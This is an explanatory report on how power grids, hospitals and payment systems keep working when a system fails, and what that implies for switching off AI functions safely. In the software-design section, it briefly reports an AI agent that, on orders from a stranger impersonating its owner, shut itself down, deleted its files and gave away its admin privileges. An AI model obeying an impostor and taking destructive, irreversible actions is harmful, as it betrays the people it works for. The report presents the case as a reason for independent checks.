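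Most power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. After a total blackout, engineers can bring in power from a neighbouring grid, which the European Commission's code calls a "top-down" strategy. They can also work "bottom-up" from a few stations that can start unaided, an ability known as *black start*. Such a station energises a short stretch of line, supplies the power to start other stations, and reconnects customers in small blocks. Engineers later join the resulting islands of powered grid. Under the code, one grid company manages the frequency in each connected region and one manages the joining of two regions, so that neighbouring companies do not work against each other.

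The frequency formula explains why the blocks must be small. On an island with 500 MW of running capacity and no immediate reserve, reconnecting a 50 MW district creates a 10% shortfall. That is as severe for the island as suddenly losing a tenth of all generation would be for the whole European grid.

*Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) describes how the two countries restored power. Spain started with power from France and Morocco and added black-start stations later. Portugal started with two black-start stations and then received help from Spain. Portugal's grid was back shortly after midnight and Spain's by about 4 a.m. Several of Spain's attempts to build islands failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and neighbouring zones had to re-energise these regions.

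Power Magazine reports that some black-start units were hard to start and that solar plants the operators could not control made the islands unstable. Voice communications also failed at distribution companies and generators. The European Commission's code already required those with a role in the restoration plan to have backup equipment and backup power for voice calls. The panel now recommends realistic restart tests every three years and communications that work for at least 24 hours without the public networks. An institution that relies on people to replace an AI function also has to plan the return to normal, and may need reliable voice communications more than it needs software.

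### When the control room loses its software

Control-room software collects measurements from across the grid and raises an alarm when something is wrong. Other programs typically run every five or ten minutes to simulate the failure of each line or power station. If all this software stops, electricity still flows, because generators and protective switches respond to local measurements. But the operators can no longer see how close the grid is to trouble.

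The joint US–Canadian task force that investigated the blackout of 14 August 2003 found that the alarm program at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, stopped working soon after 14:14 that day. Nobody in the control room noticed. The main computer running the program failed at 14:41. The stalled program then moved to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Technicians knew that the computers had failed and restarted them, but did not check with the operators that the alarms were working again.

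Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected. Neighbouring companies telephoned with signs of trouble, but the operators saw no alarms and did not grasp how serious the situation was. The organisation that oversaw the regional grid could not fully monitor it either, because an analyst had turned off the automatic running of a key program to correct an error, then forgotten to turn it back on. The program was fully working again at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade that cut off power to some 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The task force judged that shedding about 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron before the cascade could have prevented the wider blackout. But FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme there to do it, and its operators had no reason to do it by hand because they did not know there was an emergency.

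*Information Exchange and Communication, Tools and Facilities*, a chapter of the European emergency code, requires every national grid operator to have a second control room in a different place, with the critical software and at least 24 hours of backup power. Staff must be able to move operations there within three hours. They must practise the move every year and test the main and backup critical software at least every three years, under the European Commission's testing rules.

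These rules protect well against a fire or power failure in the main building, but less well against a fault that both rooms share. FirstEnergy lost its backup to such a fault, as did NATS twenty years later. Three hours is also longer than the events in Ohio took, where less than two hours passed between the alarm failure and the cascade. Until the backup is ready, operators depend on telephone calls and substation staff, and they have to realise that they need them. In 2003, a separate, very simple program to check whether the alarms were working would have helped more than a second building.

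Control rooms use machine learning mainly for forecasting. Britain's grid operator, for example, has worked with the non-profit Open Climate Fix to predict solar output from satellite images. If an operator had to withdraw such a forecast, it could return to an older forecasting method and keep more power stations in reserve to cover the larger errors. This would cost money, but customers would notice nothing. An AI function that filtered alarms would be much harder to remove safely, because control-room staff could mistake an empty alarm screen for a quiet grid, as they did in Ohio.

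### How far the comparison with AI goes

Hospitals and banks could copy much of this by agreeing in advance which AI functions to switch off first, which measurement triggers each step, and who may act without asking. They could require a written explanation afterwards, as the European code does, so that staff don't delay an urgent stop to seek approval. For instance, a hospital might have AI drafting stop automatically when more than 200 drafted messages are waiting for a nurse's check, and resume when the number falls below 50.

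When a grid is 500 MW short, disconnecting almost any 500 MW of demand will restore the balance, as long as the lines can carry the power. AI functions usually aren't interchangeable in this way. Turning off a hospital's AI scribe, for example, won't fix a faulty sepsis model. Load shedding is a good guide to switching off AI functions only where they compete for something scarce, such as computing capacity or the time of the people who check their output.

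A hospital also has no equivalent of grid frequency, a single number that reveals a power shortage at every point on the grid at once. An AI function may produce bad results while queues are short and computers are running normally, so the hospital needs a separate measure for each function. Some of these measures, such as missed cases of sepsis, are known only days later.

Voltage is a closer match for an AI function because it has to be controlled locally. Spain was still exporting electricity when its grid began to fail, and reactors in the north could have done little for the voltage in Andalusia. The fallback for an AI function also has to be in the right place. A ward that loses its sepsis alerts needs someone on that ward who can recognise sepsis, however many staff the hospital has elsewhere.

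## What happens to patients when a hospital loses its digital systems?

A hospital that loses its electronic patient records can keep treating people, but staff work more slowly and have less information about each patient. Hospitals call this *downtime* and keep written procedures for it, which are probably the closest most of them have to a plan for losing an AI function. Researchers have measured what happens to patients when downtime lasts for weeks, but they have much less evidence about what happens when hospitals deliberately turn off clinical AI.

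### Working on paper

*Contingency Planning* (2025) sets out what an American hospital should do when it loses its digital systems. It is one of eight safety guides for electronic records from ONC, the office in the US health department that coordinates health information technology.

Someone first has to declare that the system is down. The hospital's written policy should set out when to do this and who then takes charge, on both the clinical and the technical side. A very slow system can count as down. ONC suggests an average response time above five seconds over an hour as one threshold, because people who type ahead of a slow screen can enter commands in the wrong field. The hospital then has to tell everyone. Email and internet telephones may have failed along with the records, so ONC recommends a separate channel, such as a chain of mobile phone calls.

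Staff next open a read-only copy of the records, which the hospital should update at least every hour. A nurse can use it to look up a patient's medicines and allergies and print them, but can't enter new orders. Those go on paper forms, which people carry around the building. Each ward should hold enough forms to look after its patients for at least eight hours. SecureWorld (2024), a cybersecurity news site, reports that laboratory results arrive by hand, which delays treatment, and that nurses can no longer monitor patients remotely. Patients who arrive during the downtime get temporary record numbers.

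Meanwhile, engineers may start a backup system. ONC recommends that a large hospital keep a backup more than 50 miles away that can run the entire record system within eight hours. Ideally, the hospital starts switching to it before the outage has lasted two hours. The hospital can also ask ambulances to take patients elsewhere (*diversion*), which shifts some of its workload to neighbouring hospitals.

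When the system returns, staff have to enter the records they kept on paper during the outage. ONC recommends entering orders as coded data rather than just scanning the sheets, because software can't check a picture of a handwritten order for a dangerous combination of drugs. Staff must also match each temporary patient number to the right permanent record. New orders keep arriving while they do this, which slows the recovery.

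A hospital's record system constantly exchanges messages with the laboratory, the pharmacy and outside organisations. ONC recommends emptying the message queues before stopping or restarting a connection, because messages in transit can otherwise disappear or become corrupted without warning. For a hospital, losing a message, such as an order for a blood test, may be more dangerous than having one stay in the queue, which caused repeated shutdowns in the British air traffic failure.

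ONC bases these recommendations on research and expert opinion, and they do not show what hospitals do in practice. The guide warns that many hospitals probably have staff who don't know how to work on paper, which is one reason it recommends an unannounced drill every year.

### Hours, weeks and months

Being able to work on paper for eight hours is enough for most short failures. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world, and someone had to repair each one by hand. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on American hospitals. They could do this because they were already probing hospitals' internet addresses every few hours to detect cyberattacks. Of the 2,232 hospitals with available data, 759 (34%) showed a disruption.

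The researchers then investigated each of the 1,098 affected services. They classed 239 as dealing directly with patient care, including systems for viewing scans, portals for reading patient records and fetal monitors. More than half were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify. For 52 hospital organisations whose record-system connections stopped responding, the median outage was 5.1 hours, but a quarter of the outages lasted longer than about eight hours. During one of these longer outages, a ward with only the recommended stock of paper could have run out.

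These measurements came from outside the hospitals, so a connection that looks dead from the internet may still work inside the building. Tully and colleagues also did not measure what happened to patients. The study shows how many hospitals one supplier can disrupt at once, even one whose product has no medical purpose.

Ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's data until it pays, causes much longer interruptions. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a 2025 article on the CrowdStrike failure, puts the average downtime after a successful attack on a hospital at more than 24 days. In *‘The Pitt’ shows an ER getting shut down by a cyberattack*, Tully and Dameff (2026) cite a count of 445 such attacks on hospitals and clinics in 2025, and describe one in early 2026 that closed more than 30 clinics of the University of Mississippi Medical Center and disrupted the state's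 only top-level trauma centre.

Ireland had one of the longest recoveries after ransomware struck the HSE, its public health service, on 14 May 2021. According to a review by the consultancy PwC (2021), the HSE responded by switching off all its IT systems and disconnecting the national health network from the internet. This cut off the attackers but also left healthcare staff without any of the systems the HSE provided. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that 31 of Ireland's 54 acute hospitals cancelled services ranging from surgery to radiotherapy.

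Ireland's HSE shut down all its IT systems and had little chance of shutting down only some. To leave the healthy systems running, it would have had to know which ones the attackers had reached. SC Media reports that its security team did not detect the attackers' movements until the ransomware was activated. More than 80% of its IT was affected. PwC's reviewers thought the clinical harm could have been far more severe.

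Switching everything back on took far longer. The HSE refused to pay, but the attackers released the decryption keys anyway after six days, according to The HIPAA Journal. The HSE didn't finish decrypting its servers until 21 September, 130 days after the shutdown, and 12 of its 1,087 applications still hadn't been restored. It had the keys for almost all of that time, so the delay came from the work of restoring systems. An institution that plans how to stop an AI function should also estimate how long restarting it would take.

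### Deaths during ransomware attacks

In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) tested whether losing computers for a few weeks kills hospital patients. The answer was not obvious. Much research finds that American hospitals give more treatment than is useful, so a hospital forced to do less might do no harm. They linked records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, to a database they had built of cyberattacks between 2016 and 2021.

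A hospital under attack turns some patients away, and those it still admits may be sicker or healthier than usual, so simply comparing death rates before and during an attack would mislead. The researchers therefore studied patients who were already in hospital when the attack began. They compared them with patients admitted in the five weeks before the attack who had gone home or died by the time it started.

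Patients still in bed on any given day tend to be sicker than those who have already left, attack or no attack. To remove this difference, the researchers made the same comparison at similar hospitals elsewhere in the same state and subtracted one gap from the other:

effect of attack = (*D*₁ − *D*₀) at attacked hospitals − (*D*₁ − *D*₀) at other hospitals.

Here *D*₁ is the death rate among patients in hospital when the attack began, and *D*₀ is the rate among those whose stay had already ended. The calculation also adjusted for age, chronic illness, intensive care and other characteristics.

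The attacks raised the in-hospital death rate by 1.27 percentage points, according to the appendix by Neprash and colleagues. That is about 13 more deaths for every 1,000 patients, an increase of about a third over the average rate of 3.74%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.1 points, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. A second comparison, with hospitals attacked later, gave an increase of 1.40 points. Leaving out the two largest attacks lowered the first estimate only slightly, to 1.15 points, but made it less certain.

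*Hacked to Pieces?*, an earlier working paper by the same three researchers, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, found that the number of patients fell by 17% to 25% in the first week, depending on the type of care, and returned to normal within three weeks. The number of emergency patients arriving by ambulance fell by 26%, and outpatient revenue from imaging fell by 44%. The number of clinicians at work did not change noticeably, but they had lost much of the information they normally work with.

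The rise in deaths was larger in the 31 attacks where news reports described diverted ambulances or delayed care, which is consistent with disruption being the cause. But McGlave and colleagues found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some patients who died in hospital during an attack may have been so ill that they would have died within weeks anyway, or the 30-day measure may have included too many unrelated deaths to reveal an effect.

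The length of an interruption probably also matters. The WannaCry virus hit more than 80 hospitals in Britain's National Health Service in 2017 but was halted within 24 hours, and a later analysis found no difference in mortality. This is only one case, and the British and American studies used different methods.

None of this research can show how much harm came from losing any particular system, because a hospital under attack may lose its records, scans, drug dispensing and AI alerts together. The increase of a third therefore can't be used to estimate the effect of switching off one AI function.

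### The hospitals next door

On the evening of 1 May 2021, ransomware hit a healthcare organisation in San Diego that ran four hospitals with more than 1,300 beds. Its staff went back to paper records and ambulances went elsewhere. The disruption lasted four weeks. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) compared the four weeks before, during and after the attack at two nearby emergency departments whose computers were working normally.

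| Two neighbouring emergency departments | Four weeks before | During the attack | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average visits a day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left before a clinician saw them | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment space | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Median stay in the department before admission | 10.2 hours | 13.7 hours | 11.3 hours |
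| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |

Visits rose by only 15%, but the number of people who gave up waiting more than doubled, probably because the departments had little spare capacity. The neighbouring hospitals also began to turn ambulances away. Across the county, hospitals' combined time on diversion rose from a median of 27 hours a day to 47.

Stroke patients still seem to have received prompt care. The median time from arrival to a brain scan was 19 minutes before the attack and 18 during it. Too few patients received clot-dissolving drugs or surgery for a useful comparison of treatment times. Hospitals may have prioritized their most urgent patients and let others wait.

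Dameff and colleagues had no comparison group from another region, so some of the changes may have had other causes, such as the season or a rise in infections. They also lacked data from the county's other two large hospital groups and did not study deaths. Clinicians told them that the first two weeks were the worst, before hospitals improvised workarounds for the missing systems.

The evidence on deaths at neighbouring hospitals is mixed. Neprash and colleagues found no significant increase in deaths among patients who were already in nearby hospitals when an attack began. They estimated a rise of 0.13 percentage points for hospitals in the same region, with a margin of error that makes a rise of more than about 0.4 points unlikely. Tully and Dameff report that in their team's research, a cyberattack cut the odds of surviving a cardiac arrest without severe brain damage by nearly 90% at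 nearby hospitals. Both findings could be right, because cardiac arrests are a small share of all cases and minutes matter far more for those patients than for most patients already in hospital.

The neighbouring hospitals in San Diego could help because their computers still worked. If a provider withdrew an AI model from every hospital in a region on the same day, no hospital could send its extra work to a neighbour. A hospital that plans to divert patients as its fallback should therefore check whether its neighbours use the same supplier.

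### Switching off an alert

The University of Michigan gave up far less than the hospitals in these studies when it paused the sepsis alerts that its nurses had complained about. Nurses could still take temperatures, the laboratory could still test blood and doctors could still order antibiotics, which are the steps that find and treat sepsis.

Even the newer version of Epic's model missed more than a third of sepsis cases in the Boston test, so nurses and doctors needed their own ways to spot the disease while the alerts were on. An imperfect tool can keep such fallback methods in use, but a hospital with a much better model might be tempted to drop its routine checks.

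Care continued while Michigan's alerts were off, but the study that reported the pause counted alerts and did not follow patients. It therefore can't show whether care was as good, or rule out that some patients got antibiotics later than they would have with the alerts on.

Even with that gap in the evidence, the two kinds of loss clearly differ. A sepsis model reads pulses and test results from the patient record, so it fails if the record fails, but the record doesn't need the sepsis score. A hospital that switches off an advisory function still has everything it used before adopting it, as long as it has kept the older way of working. Losing the record system takes away the information and the means of ordering that both the AI and its fallback rely on.

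Some AI functions lie between the two. An AI scribe's draft becomes part of the record once the doctor signs it, and the next doctor relies on it. If the scribe stops and an overworked doctor writes shorter notes or none, the record gets worse, and so does the information available to any model that reads it. A scan sorter is advisory as long as radiologists have time to look through the queue themselves. If the hospital has cut their number since introducing the sorter, it can no longer return to its old way of working. Research on endoscopists who work with AI suggests that skills may fade too.

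### Plans for losing a clinical AI tool

American guidance now treats the loss of AI as a kind of downtime. ONC's *Organizational Responsibilities* (2025) recommends that hospitals have a policy for running processes that "have become dependent on AI automation" when the AI isn't available. It also recommends giving anyone in the IT department written instructions and the authority to turn off an AI system at any hour if there is a problem. ONC rates the evidence for its AI recommendations as only medium and advises small organisations to wait for better evidence.

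A technician with the authority to switch off a function at any hour could do so before the wards have been warned that their alerts will stop. The written instructions should therefore list whom to phone on each ward, and the few functions that must be switched off immediately whatever the consequences, such as one that is sending wrong doses to the pharmacy.

ONC's downtime procedure for records suggests most of what a downtime policy for AI should contain, though ONC doesn't set one out. For an AI scribe, the clinic needs a rule for declaring the tool down, perhaps when drafts take more than ten minutes to appear. Doctors then type or dictate their notes. If the scribe normally saves three minutes a patient, a doctor who sees 20 patients has an extra hour of writing that day, so the clinic may have to cancel a few appointments. The clinic also has to find out whether drafts of the morning's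 recorded consultations will still arrive. If they won't, the doctors should write those notes the same day, while they remember what the patients told them.

A plan for scan sorting has to cover the return to normal as well as a substitute rule for the reading order. When the software comes back, it may sort only new scans and leave those from the outage in the order they arrived. A radiologist who trusts the restored list could then miss an urgent scan from the previous night. Staff need to run the outage scans through the software or read them first, much as they re-enter paper orders after a records failure.

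ONC's record-keeping advice would help with both plans. ONC recommends logging each use of an AI system, including the time, patient, responsible clinician, input and output. With this log, staff can list the alerts and drafts that were still open when a function stopped. ONC also recommends an inventory of clinical AI systems, but its suggested entries leave out who else uses each system's output. In its downtime guide, ONC partly fills this gap by asking hospitals to list all connections between systems, although that list would miss anyone who only reads the output on a screen.

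Hospitals also need to retire tools permanently. CHCANYS, an association of community health centres in New York State, presents a life cycle for health AI in which an audit informs the decision to maintain, refine or "sunset" a system. ONC recommends regular tests on the hospital's own data because a model's accuracy can decline as patients and medical practice change. The results can give a hospital grounds for its decision, but many hospitals have no formal process for making one. According to CHCANYS, 72% of health systems use or are trying out AI, and under 30% have a formal framework for governing it.

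Poor records make it harder to retire an AI tool. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) warns that many healthcare organisations have incomplete or outdated lists of their suppliers, so a hospital may not know every place where a supplier's model is in use. As a precaution, the hospital can run a tool in silent mode, with its output hidden, for a few weeks before removing it. People who relied on the tool without telling anyone would then probably complain, and the hospital could restore the output the same day.

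## How do payment systems keep working when a part is missing?

If a shop's terminal can't reach the customer's bank, the card network or the chip in the card can approve the payment instead, and the money moves later. These fallbacks keep shops open but allow some extra fraud and unpaid debt, so card companies and banks limit how much a customer can spend this way. A bank that switches off its AI fraud checks faces the same trade-off.

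### One card payment, step by step

Suppose a customer buys €60 of groceries. The shop's terminal sends a request to the *acquirer*, the company that processes card payments for the shop. The acquirer forwards it through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the *issuer*, the bank that provided the card. The issuer checks the account, looks for signs of fraud and replies within seconds. Money moves only later, when the issuer charges the customer and pays the acquirer, and the acquirer pays the shop. Finance Finland (2026), a trade association, points out that a failure at one company disrupts the whole chain unless that company has prepared for it, but that each company can build its own backup.

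If a card issuer's computers fail, the card network can approve or decline payments on its behalf, which the industry calls *stand-in processing*. The issuer agrees the rules beforehand, such as approving purchases below €100, and learns afterwards what the network approved. Oliver Wyman's *Open For Business*, a report Visa commissioned, says global networks can include AI fraud checks in this service. A bank that withdraws its own fraud model might therefore use the network's, unless both depend on the same supplier.

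If the shop has lost its connection, the card's chip can approve the payment by itself once the customer enters the PIN. *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025), a memo from the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, describes two limits on these payments. The *floor limit* is the most a shop can accept in one offline purchase at the issuer's risk. The *offline limit* is the total a card can spend before it must contact the issuer again. With a floor limit of €200 and an offline limit of €300, the customer could buy €60 of groceries five times, and the chip would decline the sixth purchase. The next online approval resets the total. An offline chip can't check the bank balance or whether the owner has reported the card stolen, so the limits cap what the issuer can lose.

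A shop can also accept the card first and ask for approval when the connection returns, which is called *deferred authorisation*. Visa's version kept its cards usable at many shops during the Spanish blackout of April 2025, according to Oliver Wyman. Instant bank transfers had no such fallback because they need a live connection. If the issuer later refuses the payment, the shop usually bears the loss, so deferred authorisation is riskier for the shop than approval by the chip.

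### Visa's half-failed switch

Automatic backups usually take over when the main system stops. On 1 June 2018, part of Visa's European system failed but kept running, and customers across Europe had their cards refused.

Visa had two British data centres, either of which could process all its European transactions. Each had two core switches, which direct data traffic, so that one could replace the other. In a letter quoted in Computer Weekly's *Visa reveals 'rare' datacentre switch fault as root cause*, Visa told a parliamentary committee that a component in one switch had suffered a "very rare partial failure" that prevented the backup switch from activating. The faulty centre also kept trying to synchronise its messages with the healthy one. This created a backlog that slowed both, according to American Banker's *Visa blames European outage on systems it had been phasing out*.

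Staff learned of the fault at 14:35 but took until about 19:10 to shut the faulty system down completely. About 35% of transactions failed during two peaks, one of ten minutes and one of fifty, and about 7% failed the rest of the time. In total, 5.2 million of 51.2 million transactions failed. Visa wrote in its letter that its newer global system could remove a failing component within minutes, with a single command. An AI function that partly fails could obstruct its fallback in the same way, for example by continuing to fill a queue that both use, so staff need a way to cut its connections as well as stop the model.

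Poor communication made the disruption worse. *Draft specific direction 9*, a proposal from the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, notes that some shops stopped taking all cards, even those on networks that were working. Customers may also not have realised their Visa debit cards still worked at cash machines. An independent review found that Visa's announcements were late and irregular and didn't tell people what to do. The Bank of England (2019) later used its legal powers to make Visa carry out all the review's recommendations.

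### The T2 outage of 27 February 2025

Banks in the euro area settle large and urgent payments with one another through T2, a system run by the European Central Bank (ECB) and national central banks. In 2025 it handled an average of 431,067 euro payments a day, worth €1.9 trillion, according to the ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025*. A related system, T2S, settles trades in shares and bonds.

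T2S began to fail at 08:07 and T2 at 10:15, according to *On the treatment of settlement fails* (2025), a statement by ESMA, the EU's markets regulator. A storage hardware component and the mechanism meant to replace it had broken at the same time. The ECB says its vendor considered this unprecedented. Reuters' *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025) reports that technicians first blamed the shared database. Moving to the backup site would have copied any database error there, so staff searched the transactions for the error instead. They found the hardware fault only in the afternoon, began the move shortly before 16:00 and resumed settlement at 18:00.

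In the British air traffic failure, the backup had the same fault and shut down too. T2's backup site was sound, but staff didn't use it for hours because they feared it shared the fault. Before an institution switches from one AI model to another, it has to be able to tell quickly whether the problem is in the model or in the data that both models would receive.

T2 also had an emergency channel, which managers opened at 11:30 for critical payments. Participants had to submit each payment by hand, and only a few dozen went through. Welfare payments to more than 15,000 mostly elderly and poor Greeks arrived late, as did many Austrian salaries and pensions. The next day was payday for many public employees, so a longer outage could have affected millions of people.

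The ECB kept T2 open until midnight to work through the queue, but a longer day helps only if the banks can stay open too. In a survey of 107 participants, *Market consultation on the effectiveness of cut-off delays* (Körner, 2026) found that about 60% could cope with a delay until at least 22:00, but only about a third could have continued past midnight.

The ECB drew up 20 corrective actions and had completed most by the end of 2025. T2 still failed again on 29 June and 6 July 2026 because of a software update, according to PYMNTS's *Europe's Central Bank Suffers 2 Payments Outages in 1 Week*. However, the European Supervisory Authorities' *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT related incidents* (2026) found that two thirds of major technology incidents at EU financial firms caused little or no disruption to customers and transactions.

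### Offline cards in the Nordic countries

Two real failures less than a year apart have tested Denmark's payment fallback. On 19 July 2025, a component failed at a supplier to Nets, the company that processes about 80% of Danish card payments. Many shops could not take digital payments, and traffic backed up at toll bridges. Oliver Wyman reports that some shops had an offline option but didn't know about it.

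By spring 2026, Danish adults could pay offline for at least a week in most nationwide supermarket chains, by card or with a phone wallet such as Apple Pay, according to the Danish Payments Council's *Status of the card payment contingency measure in Denmark*. Pharmacies were due to follow by the end of September. When Nets failed again in May, many grocery customers did not notice, according to Danmarks Nationalbank's *Danes are paying more digitally* (2026). This evidence is encouraging but imprecise, because the central bank gives no figures, and the bank also helped set up the scheme.

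People also used cash and made far more instant transfers during both outages. But MobilePay, Denmark's main payment app, is only partly independent of cards. Oliver Wyman explains that transfers between people go directly from account to account, while payments to shops have used some of the same processing systems as cards.

Sweden's offline card payment scheme began on 1 July 2026 and covers food, medicine and fuel for disruptions of up to seven days. Its floor limit is meant to be at least 2,000 kronor, roughly €200, and the offline limit on new cards should cover a household's essential shopping for a week. Terminals must try to get online approval first. The scheme requires a physical card and PIN, so the Riksbank urges people in *Offline card payments* (2026) to keep both to hand. People who have paid by phone for years may have forgotten their PIN.

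In Norway, shops can use a backup for the national card system, BankAxept, and accept a PIN or a signature with identification. The issuing bank must manually approve purchases above 2,500 Norwegian kroner, according to BankAxept's *Backup solution*. According to RegAlert's *Offline card payments* (2026), Iceland has allowed offline purchases of necessities up to 50,000 krónur per card since July 2026, but holders of older cards must first activate the function by making a payment with their PIN. Those who have not done this cannot pay offline.

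### Switching off the fraud score

Most card payments now pass through an AI function that estimates how likely each one is to be fraudulent. If a bank has to withdraw its model, its connections still work, so it can check the PIN, the balance and the list of stolen cards, but it no longer has the fraud estimates.

In this invented example, customers spend €4 million an hour with the bank's cards, and fraud losses are normally 0.1% of that, or €4,000 an hour. Payments of up to €100 make up 60% of the spending.

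| What the bank does for an hour | Sales refused | Fraud above the normal €4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | €4,000,000 | None |
| Accepts everything, and fraud rises to 0.3% | None | €8,000 |
| Accepts everything, criminals notice, and fraud reaches 5% | None | €196,000 |
| Accepts only payments up to €100, and fraud is 1% of these | €1,600,000 | €20,000 |

Comparing refused sales directly with stolen money overstates the shops' losses and makes refusing everything look like a bad choice, even if criminals notice. Some customers will pay in cash or come back the next day, and a shop that loses a sale still has the goods. If shops make a profit of 5% on their sales, refusing everything costs them at most €200,000, about the same as the extra fraud in the worst case.

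If the bank earns a fee of 0.2% on each sale and bears all the fraud, it loses money whenever fraud exceeds 0.2% of sales. At 0.3% it would do better to refuse every payment, although that would cost customers and shops far more than it would save the bank. These conflicting interests may be one reason the Riksbank had to bring banks, card networks and shops together to agree who would bear the risk of offline payments.

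Spending limits are a compromise between approving every payment and refusing them all. A limit on each payment allows small purchases but blocks the large ones that most attract thieves. A limit on each card's total spending also stops losses from growing over time. If criminals hold 500 stolen cards and each can spend at most €200 before the bank contacts its owner, they can take no more than €100,000, however long the model is off. Without limits, fraud at 5% would cost that much every half hour.

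The bank has to choose these limits in advance, because many victims report fraud only days later. It could also accept nearly everything for the first hour, before criminals notice, and then tighten the limits. Visa's experience shows that shops and customers need prompt instructions, but a public notice that fraud checks are off would invite theft, so the bank can tell people what they may spend without giving the reason.

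### Deciding how long is too long

British financial regulators make firms decide in advance how much disruption is acceptable. Under rules published in 2021, banks, insurers and other large financial firms must identify their *important business services*, those whose disruption could seriously harm customers or the financial system. For each service, a firm must set an *impact tolerance*, the greatest disruption it can accept, including a maximum length of time. It must also record the people, technology and suppliers the service needs, and test whether it could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible conditions. Since March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within their tolerances in such conditions. Visa's failure was one of the incidents behind this work, according to a government answer published by Parallel Parliament.

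The tolerance applies to the service customers use, such as paying by card, and a fraud model is only one part of that service. A bank could therefore leave its fraud model off for a month without breaching the tolerance, as long as its limits and fixed rules kept payments going safely.

If the fallback takes time to start, the tolerance also sets a deadline for deciding to use it:

time left to decide = tolerance − time needed to start the fallback.

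Suppose a bank can tolerate four hours without card payments and needs two hours to restart them on another system. Its managers then have two hours to decide whether to switch, even if they haven't found the cause. Once T2 began moving to its backup site, it also took about two hours to resume settlement, but the move started nearly eight hours after the first trouble. British rules don't cover T2, though the ECB now plans to work backwards in a similar way. According to Körner, it will estimate how long critical payments would take on its emergency system and subtract that from 22:00 to find when preparations must begin.

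A time limit works less well for a service that is only partly broken. During Visa's failure, 91% of British transactions went through normally, so the company could say it never had a full outage. The ECB acknowledges that its availability figure for T2 does not measure the effect of partial outages. A faulty fraud model that wrongly refuses 7% of payments would cause similar trouble while appearing to run normally. A bank should therefore also set a tolerance, as the British rules allow, for the share of good payments it refuses.

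### Many banks, few suppliers

A bank's fallback may fail if many other banks need it on the same day. Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, warns in *Financial infrastructure 2026* that several critical financial functions depend on a few suppliers of cloud services and core software. If a global supplier restricted or ended its service, Norwegian firms would have limited ability to replace it within a reasonable time.

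Norges Bank thinks advanced AI could increase this dependence. Until recently, the models best at finding software flaws, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, were available mainly to large technology companies. Those companies can use the models to make their own products safer, which may strengthen their position as suppliers. Security tests at Norwegian financial firms also found that many used the same security companies and software. If an attack hit these firms at once, they might have to wait for help from the same specialists.

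These findings concern technology suppliers and cybersecurity and don't show how many banks share a fraud model. But if one supplier withdrew such a model from twenty banks at once, criminals could try stolen cards at all twenty. EU law already requires banks to plan how to leave suppliers that support critical functions. Norwegian financial firms also had to report their technology contracts to the country's financial supervisor by March 2026. The supervisor could use these reports to count the banks that share an AI supplier, if the entries identify the model behind each product.

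## How is software built so that one AI function can be switched off?

Programmers can make an AI function removable by giving it its own switch, separating its accounts and queues from those of other functions, and connecting a fallback. These measures let an institution stop new work quickly, but they help less with work the function has already done, which is a serious gap when the function is an agent.

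### A switch for each function

The simplest switch is a setting, often called a *feature flag*, that the hospital's software reads before each call to the AI model. The software sends the patient's data to the model if the flag for sepsis scores is on, and uses the fallback if it is off. A technician can change the setting in seconds because nobody has to install a new program.

Switching off a feature can take longer to affect some devices because they read their settings only when they restart or reconnect. Microsoft's internal AI standard, as Perez describes it, requires developers to document how a feature can be turned off and how long the change takes to reach everywhere the feature runs.

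A function can also be built to run only while its permission is regularly renewed. Perez describes proposals for processors that work this way. Hospital software could do the same, perhaps stopping a function that has received no new permission for five minutes. But a network fault that blocked renewal would then switch off a function that was working well, so this design suits an agent that places orders better than it suits a sepsis alert.

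The switch also has to check who is using it. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges when a stranger who had copied the owner's display name told it to. Separate software that the agent can't alter should make this check.

### Keeping functions apart

If the AI scribe and the sepsis model share an account with a provider, cancelling that account stops both. If they also share the hospital's computing limit, a faulty scribe that repeats every request ten times could delay the sepsis scores. Engineers therefore give each function its own account, queue and share of capacity. They call these divisions *bulkheads*, after the walls that confine flooding to one part of a ship.

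Programs that use the function's output need to work without it. *Implement graceful degradation*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, recommends turning "hard" dependencies into "soft" ones. A patient's record has a hard dependency on the sepsis model if the page won't open until a score arrives. With a soft dependency, the page opens anyway and shows "sepsis alerts off since 10:00", which is much safer than showing a blank or a zero.

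The guide also suggests holding new entries in a queue while a database is unavailable, so that customers can keep submitting them. A queue works for insurance requests, which can wait until the afternoon, but not for sepsis scores, because a score based on the morning's pulse may mislead a nurse later in the day.

### How much one switch should turn off

On the Boeing 737 MAX, the switches that stopped a faulty automatic function also disabled the control that pilots needed to recover.

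Pilots *trim* an airliner by adjusting the angle of its horizontal tail, which keeps the nose from pitching up or down. They normally do this with thumb switches that run an electric motor. The Boeing 737 MAX also had MCAS, software that used the motor to push the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. False sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

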